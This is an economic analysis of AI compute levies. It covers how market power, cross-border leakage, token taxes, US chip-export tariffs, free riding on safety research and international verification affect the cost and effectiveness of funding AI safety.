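Tsoy models the costs that a compute levy would raise, but not the levy itself. Higher running costs reduce sales, which gives companies less reason to prevent failures. A levy on training would also make safety training more expensive. If failures halve each time a company doubles its safety data, and the cost of safety training rises by 10 percent, a company that pays for its own training would do about 4.7 percent less safety training.

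A subsidy for safety training has the opposite effect, and Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies in the market. These companies would all gain from safer models, but each bargains with the owner separately and none pays for the full benefit. This proposal is close to a compute levy that pays for safety work, but it covers only failures that more training data can fix. A strict minimum standard would need no subsidy, but it could make the market so unprofitable that the owner leaves.

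### What customers lose when a lab leaves

The 11-company model leaves out market power because it assumes that each company is too small to affect the overall price of AI services. With only three labs, each is large enough to affect it. If n equal companies compete for a fixed amount of customer spending, each faces a demand elasticity of 5 − 4/n, so three labs charge 1.375 times their running cost. Suppose customers again spend 110 billion dollars a year and training costs each lab 9.5 billion. Each of the three labs has 10 billion left after running costs, which is just enough to cover training. A 10 percent levy raises the cost of training to 10.45 billion, so one lab leaves and the remaining two charge 1.5 times their running cost.

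| | Three labs, no levy | Two labs, 10 percent levy on training |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a multiple of running cost | 1.375 | 1.5 |
| Total units | 100 | 92 |
| Output adjusted for variety | 100 | 83 |
| Labs' combined profit above the normal return | 1.5 billion dollars | 15.8 billion dollars |
| Levy revenue | none | 1.9 billion dollars |

Customers lose the equivalent of about 18.9 billion dollars a year, ten times what the treasury collects. Most of their loss goes to the two remaining labs, whose profits rise because of the levy. The economy's net loss is only about 2.7 billion dollars, because it no longer pays for a third training run.

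If training instead cost each lab 9 billion dollars, the levy would raise that to 9.9 billion. All three labs would stay, and only their profits would fall. With so few labs, a small levy will usually either leave their number unchanged or remove a large part of the market, and a government that doesn't know the labs' costs can't predict which.

The loss is small compared with the safety gain that the racing models predict. With each life valued at $10 million, losing $18.9 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points.

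Market power could undo much of that gain. Gan assumes the prize stays the same size when a lab leaves, but a winner with fewer rivals can charge more, so the prize would probably grow. If it became nearly everything at stake, π would approach 1. Two labs would then require each month of delay to cut the danger by 8 percent, almost as much as three labs require now. The levy also selects companies by their ability to pay, so the lab that leaves might be the one that spent the most on safety.

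A common rule on research would avoid this loss of variety. Gan finds that the best rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent. That is a slightly larger reduction than losing a lab would bring, and customers would still have three labs to choose from. Rivals who agreed on such a rule among themselves could face antitrust objections. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that exempting agreements about pace from antitrust law would be harmless.

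## What changes when chips and AI services are traded

A company that leaves a market because of a levy can run its models in another country and still sell to the same customers. The estimates so far leave this out because they are based on one government taxing all buyers and sellers of compute. In practice, factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips to American designs, and data centres in many countries rent them out to customers almost anywhere. Who bears a levy depends on whether the government taxes compute where it runs, AI services where people use them, or chips as they cross a border.

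### A small country that taxes its data centres

A small country buys too few chips and sells too little compute to affect the price of either. If it taxes the compute on its territory, data-centre owners cannot charge customers more, because customers can rent servers abroad. Investors will not accept a lower return, because they can build abroad. The levy therefore falls on what cannot leave, mainly land, local power supply and local workers.

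Suppose a data centre sells 100 million dollars of compute a year. Of that, 90 million covers chips, equipment and a normal return, as it would anywhere. The other 10 million goes to the owner of the site, the power company and local staff. A 1 percent levy takes 1 million dollars, all from that 10 million, so local incomes from the data centre fall by 10 percent. If the same land, power and people could earn 9.5 million in other uses, the data centre moves away and the government collects nothing. A tax of 400,000 dollars on the site itself would leave 9.6 million in local incomes, so the data centre would stay.

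The more easily compute moves, the lower the rate that raises the most money. Let t be the share of the price that the levy takes, C the compute the country would have without a levy, and e a measure of how readily compute leaves:

compute that stays = C × (1 − t)^e

revenue = t × C × (1 − t)^e

When the government raises t slightly, it collects more on the compute that stays and loses the whole levy on the compute that leaves. The two effects cancel out when 1 − t = e × t, so revenue peaks at:

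t = 1 / (1 + e)

That is 20 percent when e is 4 and 10 percent when e is 9. The table applies the formulas to a country that would have 10 billion dollars of compute without a levy.

| Levy | Compute that stays (e = 4) | Revenue (e = 4) | Compute that stays (e = 9) | Revenue (e = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 96 million | 91% | 91 million |
| 10% | 66% | 656 million | 39% | 387 million |
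| 20% | 41% | 819 million | 13% | 268 million |
| 30% | 24% | 720 million | 4% | 121 million |

The peak is an upper limit and not a sensible target, since the country with e at 4 has lost 59 percent of its compute at a 20 percent levy. Nobody seems to have measured e for AI data centres. It is probably low in the first years and higher once companies choose sites for new data centres.

Leakage is the movement of taxed activity to places without the tax. For a small country, leakage is close to complete, so the levy changes where compute runs but hardly changes how much the world has. It can still raise money, but it cannot slow down AI. The levy can even make AI more dangerous. If 100 units of compute leave the country, each with a risk of 1, and 60 reappear in a country where each unit is twice as risky, the departure removes 100 units of risk and the reappearance adds 120. Total risk goes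 up whenever the share that reappears, multiplied by its relative risk, is above 1.

### A levy where people use AI

A government can avoid most of this leakage by charging AI services where people use them. The charge on a sale to a customer in Argentina is then the same whether the server is in Buenos Aires or Texas. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill for tokens at the point of sale. At 10 percent, an AI company would owe the customer's country 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sells. The tax is meant to help governments that lose revenue as AI replaces workers, not to fund safety research. Only final consumers would pay it, and AI companies below a certain revenue would be exempt.

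| Case | Levy by location applies | Levy by use applies |
|---|---|---|
| Local server, local user | Yes | Yes |
| Local server, foreign user | Yes | No |
| Foreign server, local user | No | Yes |
| Company runs an open model on its own local machines | Yes | No |
| Lab trains a model locally and sells it abroad | Yes | No |

Irwin and colleagues describe a plan in which the cloud company that runs the model checks the token counts for the tax authority. If the company's records are inconclusive, the authority charges a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway has taxed oil companies. As a last resort, the authority inspects the model. Irwin and colleagues accept that only the inspection would work at present, because researchers have not solved the technical problems in the other two steps.

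A country without its own data centres would also struggle to charge a levy on the amount of compute used, because the cloud company's records are abroad. It could instead charge a percentage of the price, which requires only invoices. Many countries already collect VAT this way from foreign sellers of digital services.

Self-hosting is harder to tax, because nobody bills a company for tokens when it runs a downloaded open model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring devices in the hardware and an international registry of advanced GPUs, neither of which exists at the scale required. A levy based on location would cover self-hosting, and Irwin and colleagues are open to combining their tax with a charge per operation.

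There is evidence that innovative companies move to countries with lower taxes. If the levy is charged where compute is used, a company that moved its headquarters would still pay on every sale in the country it left, so it would gain little by moving.

### A simulated country that imports its AI

Leonard Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country that buys its AI from abroad, as Britain does from American companies. The model has 2,000 households, a single representative firm, a government and a foreign sector, and it runs for 600 periods. Robots take over most routine tasks and AI takes over nearly all the cognitive ones, on a preset schedule. Every payment in the model must be income for someone else.

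The foreign owner of the AI charges a licence fee worth about 13 percent of the country's output. Companies deduct the fee as a cost, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. The owner spends the fee on shares in local companies and ends up holding 69 percent of the country's capital.

| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0% | 69% |
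| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on the value AI creates in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

In his model, Wossnig then moves servers abroad until only a fifth remain in the country, and the 10 percent levy still raises about 3.7 percent of output. As he acknowledges, this follows from the definition, because the levy falls on value created in the country and not on compute. The result shows that a levy based on use does not depend on where the servers are, but it does not show that companies couldn't avoid it in other ways. When he lets the owner book part of the fee in a low-tax country, a package of these taxes raises 5.3 percent of output instead of 7.6.

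The levy also reduces output once the foreign owner responds by supplying less AI. Wossnig tested levy rates from 0 to 40 percent and found that output fell to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, while revenue kept rising with the rate. He gives the 78 percent for the whole range of rates, so it is not an estimate for a 10 percent levy, let alone a 1 percent levy. Losses build up over time in his model, and he limits how much output can fall in each period to keep the total believable. He reports the same 78 percent in a separate test that combines the levy with the tax on licence fees, so the figure may reflect this limit more than the levy rate.

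The simulated economy is also far from today's. Its 10 percent levy raises 3.7 percent of output, so the taxed value must equal 37 percent of output, whereas 700 billion dollars of compute is a little over 2 percent of US GDP.

Critics of AI taxes say that taxing domestic providers amounts to subsidising foreign ones. Wossnig thinks this is true of a US tax on US providers but not of a British tax on AI use in Britain, where American and Chinese companies would pay the same rate. The model leaves out a different problem for Britain. The United States treats such taxes as discrimination against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated digital services taxes in several countries and approved tariffs of 25 percent in response, but then suspended the tariffs. Canada has since repealed its tax, and India has dropped a similar levy.

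### A country that sells chips to the world

Unlike a small country, the United States can raise the price foreigners pay for advanced AI chips by taxing exports, because they have few alternatives to Nvidia. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports.

Suppose many American companies compete to sell the same chip and charge what it costs them, c. An export tax raises the price abroad to P, so the country gains P − c on each chip. Let η be the elasticity of foreign demand. If the tax raises the price by another 1 percent, the country gains 1 percent of P on each chip it still sells. It also loses η percent of its sales, each of which was bringing in P − c. The best tax is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

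P = η × (P − c)

tax as a share of the foreign price = (P − c) / P = 1 / η

The best tax is 25 percent of the foreign price when the elasticity is 4, and 10 percent when it is 10. For a small exporter, whose customers can all go elsewhere, the elasticity is so large that the best tax is close to zero.

The argument is much weaker if one company sells all the chips. That company already sets its price by the same rule to maximize its profit, as the country would to maximize its total gain. The table assumes that a chip costs 20,000 dollars to make and that η is 4.

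| Who sells | Price abroad | Chips sold | Companies' profit | Tax revenue | Country's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competitors, no tax | 20,000 | 316 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many competitors, 25% tax | 26,667 | 100 | 0 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| One company, no tax | 26,667 | 100 | 667,000 | 0 | 667,000 |
| One company, 25% tax | 35,556 | 32 | 211,000 | 281,000 | 492,000 |

A 25 percent tax on chip exports is best for the exporting country when the sellers compete. When one company sells all the chips, its price is already as high as is best for the country, so the same tax pushes the price too high and reduces the country's gain by about a quarter. Nvidia is closer to the single seller, although competition from AMD may leave room for a small tax. A government that only wanted a share of Nvidia's export profits could tax those profits without raising the price.

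A 1 percent levy does far less harm. With one seller, it raises about 25,900 dollars and lowers the country's total gain by only about 400 dollars, because a small move away from the best price barely reduces that gain. Foreign buyers lose about 26,400 dollars. For the exporting country, the earlier problem with markups therefore largely doesn't apply to exported chips. The levy still destroys value by preventing sales, but foreign buyers bear nearly all of that loss.

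### The 25 percent charge on Nvidia's sales to China

The US government already takes a share of the revenue from some chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold in China. In December, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 there in return for 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a year later that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that Huang had offered 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

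The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge takes the form of a tariff on imports. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, chips made in Taiwan must travel to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before they go on to China, and the government charges the duty when they arrive. The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on grounds of national security. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt, as Jacobs notes in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*. This method could tax only chips that American companies make abroad, not chips from a factory in Arizona.

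The accounts cited here give no figure for the money the government has collected, but it was probably very little in the first months. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). By November, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, relaying Reuters, put the price at about 27,000 dollars each. If every approved chip were shipped at that price, the duty would raise about 3.9 billion dollars, a little over half of what a 1 percent levy on 700 billion dollars of compute would raise. Like other tariff revenue,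 it would go into the general budget.

The best export tax for competing sellers would be 25 percent if η were 4, but these sales provide almost no evidence about η because governments on both sides limit the quantity. The United States caps sales to China at half of what Nvidia sells to American customers. China decides on imports case by case, and most of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent may buy have to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. When a cap rather than the price limits sales, a seller already charging the most buyers will pay has to absorb the duty.

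The charge also differs from an ordinary export tax because Nvidia could not sell these chips in China without the agreement. Compared with a ban, a 25 percent duty increases exports. Huang called access to the market "a big gift" and said Nvidia would pay the same share on newer chips if asked. His willingness to pay does not show that a levy on already legal sales would be harmless. In the longer run, foreign demand could become much more sensitive to price because China is encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips.

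### What exchange rates can offset

Critics of a levy by location worry that it makes domestic companies less competitive. A government can address this with a border adjustment, which adds the levy to imports and refunds it on exports, turning it into a levy by use.

If the tax covered everything, the exchange rate would make the border adjustment almost unnecessary. Suppose one euro costs one dollar and the United States starts to charge 25 percent on every import and refund 25 percent on every export. A German machine priced at 100 euros now costs Americans 125 dollars, so they buy fewer imports and supply fewer dollars to the currency market. Foreigners want more dollars to buy American goods, which are now cheaper. The dollar rises until a euro costs 80 cents. The machine then costs 80 dollars plus 20 in tax, or 100 dollars again. With a 20-dollar refund, an American company can sell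 a 100-dollar tractor abroad for 80 dollars. That is 100 euros at the new rate, so prices are back where they started. In practice this can take years, and some contracts and debts in dollars will change in value in the meantime.

A border adjustment on AI chips and services alone would move the currency too little to offset its effect on prices. If these goods and services make up 5 percent of a country's trade, a 1 percent adjustment would raise the currency by very roughly 0.05 percent. Imported AI services would still cost about 0.95 percent more than without the adjustment, and exporters in every other industry would face a slightly stronger currency. A government that wants a compute levy to treat domestic and foreign providers alike therefore has to make the adjustment itself rather than rely on the exchange rate.

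Charging the levy on imported AI services is difficult because the compute used to provide them is hard to measure from outside. Suppose a foreign lab spent 500 million dollars on compute to train a model, and 2 percent of its sales are in the taxing country. A 1 percent levy on that share comes to 100,000 dollars, but only the lab knows how much it spent, and the same model may also run inside many other products. Refunding the levy on exports would be expensive. Google earns less than half its revenue in the United States, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, so an AI company with similar sales could claim back the levy on more than half of them.

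### Research that protects everyone

A levy raises money in one country, but the safety research it pays for can protect people in every country. Once researchers publish a method for detecting deception in AI models, a lab in any country can use it, so each government has a reason to let others pay for the research.

Suppose a research programme costs 7 billion dollars and lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. That prevents 340 expected deaths in the United States, worth 3.4 billion dollars at 10 million dollars a life, so a government that counts only Americans would turn the programme down. The programme also prevents about 7,700 expected deaths elsewhere. Even if other governments valued a life at an average of 2 million dollars, the benefit to the world would be about 19 billion dollars. A country of 6 million people that valued a life at 10 million dollars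 would gain only 60 million dollars, so it would pay almost nothing on its own.

If the same money lowered the risk by 0.0003 percentage points, the benefit to Americans would be 10.2 billion dollars, and the United States could reasonably pay for all of it. Free riding would then be unfair to American taxpayers, but the research would still happen. The paying country also gets some benefits that others do not, such as trained researchers and the ability to make its own labs use the results. A levy on exported chips would shift part of the cost to foreign buyers, so other countries would help pay for research that also protects them.

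Governments also worry that a rival without a levy will take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model from the earlier papers to two countries, one of them six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and slows down, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed.

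The model does not include a levy, but its equations allow a rough estimate of the effect. If a 1 percent levy reduces compute by 0.83 percent, as in the earlier example, the leader's 18-month takeoff becomes about a day and a half longer. The 75 percent levy, which would raise 300 billion dollars and cut compute by 37 percent, adds less than three months, and the leader would still move about six times as fast as the follower could on its own. In this model, a small levy poses little risk to the lead, but it also adds little time for safety research.

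Larger restraints by a single country can backfire. Gan finds that if the leading country caps its monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the danger from the leader's own AI falls but the danger to the world rises. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

### A levy that several countries share

If every country with large data centres charged the same rate, companies could not avoid the levy by moving. A common levy of 1 percent would cut the world's compute by only about 0.83 percent in the earlier case where supply can expand easily, whereas a 1 percent levy in the small country with e at 4 drives out 4 percent of its compute. The burden would also shift from local land and power back to the buyers and sellers of compute everywhere.

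The agreement would not need to include every country. Irwin and colleagues suggest a coalition large enough to resist American and Chinese pressure, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy and AI laws. The global minimum tax on corporate profits offers one way to deal with countries that stay out. It sets a floor of 15 percent for large multinationals, and if one country charges less, others may collect the difference, so a country gains nothing by staying out. A coalition could apply the same rule to AI services from countries without a compute levy, although measuring the compute inside those countries would be a problem. More than 140 countries backed the corporate tax reform, but Windfall Trust reports that the minimum tax will now go ahead without covering American multinationals. A compute levy with the same exemption would miss most of the largest AI companies.

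A levy on chips at the point of manufacture would need even fewer countries to take part, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Taiwan could in principle charge every buyer in the world, and buyers could not avoid the charge by moving their data centres. But Taiwan has little reason to do so, since the levy would mostly help its competitors in South Korea and China.

Members of any agreement also need a way to check on one another, because states may not sign if they cannot tell whether others are complying (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Gan calculates what such checking could be worth for a much stronger agreement, in which both countries pause capability research. Gan assumes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, and that if one breaks the pause without being caught in time, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets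 0.6.

A 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating, which then brings an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, no better than keeping the agreement. Inspectors have as many months to find the programme as the follower needs to catch up. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, this falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. With less time, more inspections are needed, and they cost money. After 18.9 months they cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains by not racing, and the agreement no longer holds.

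| Change to the agreement | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |

If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, but only if the danger ends for everyone when one country completes its takeoff. Otherwise, even a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

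Countries would find it easier to keep an agreement on a common levy than one on a pause. AI development would continue under a levy, so rivals would not have the chance to catch up with companies that had stopped. A government that secretly dropped a 1 percent levy would put its companies ahead by about a day and a half. Governments could use customs and tax records for much of the checking. But members would also benefit much less from a levy than from a pause, so they would not be willing to pay for many inspectors.

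The simplest way for a government to cheat would be to charge its AI companies the full levy and return the money to them as cheap electricity or research contracts. Its tax records would still be accurate, so members would have to report how they spend the revenue as well as how much they collect. Earmarking the revenue for a safety research fund helps, because other countries can check whether the fund received the money and what it paid for.
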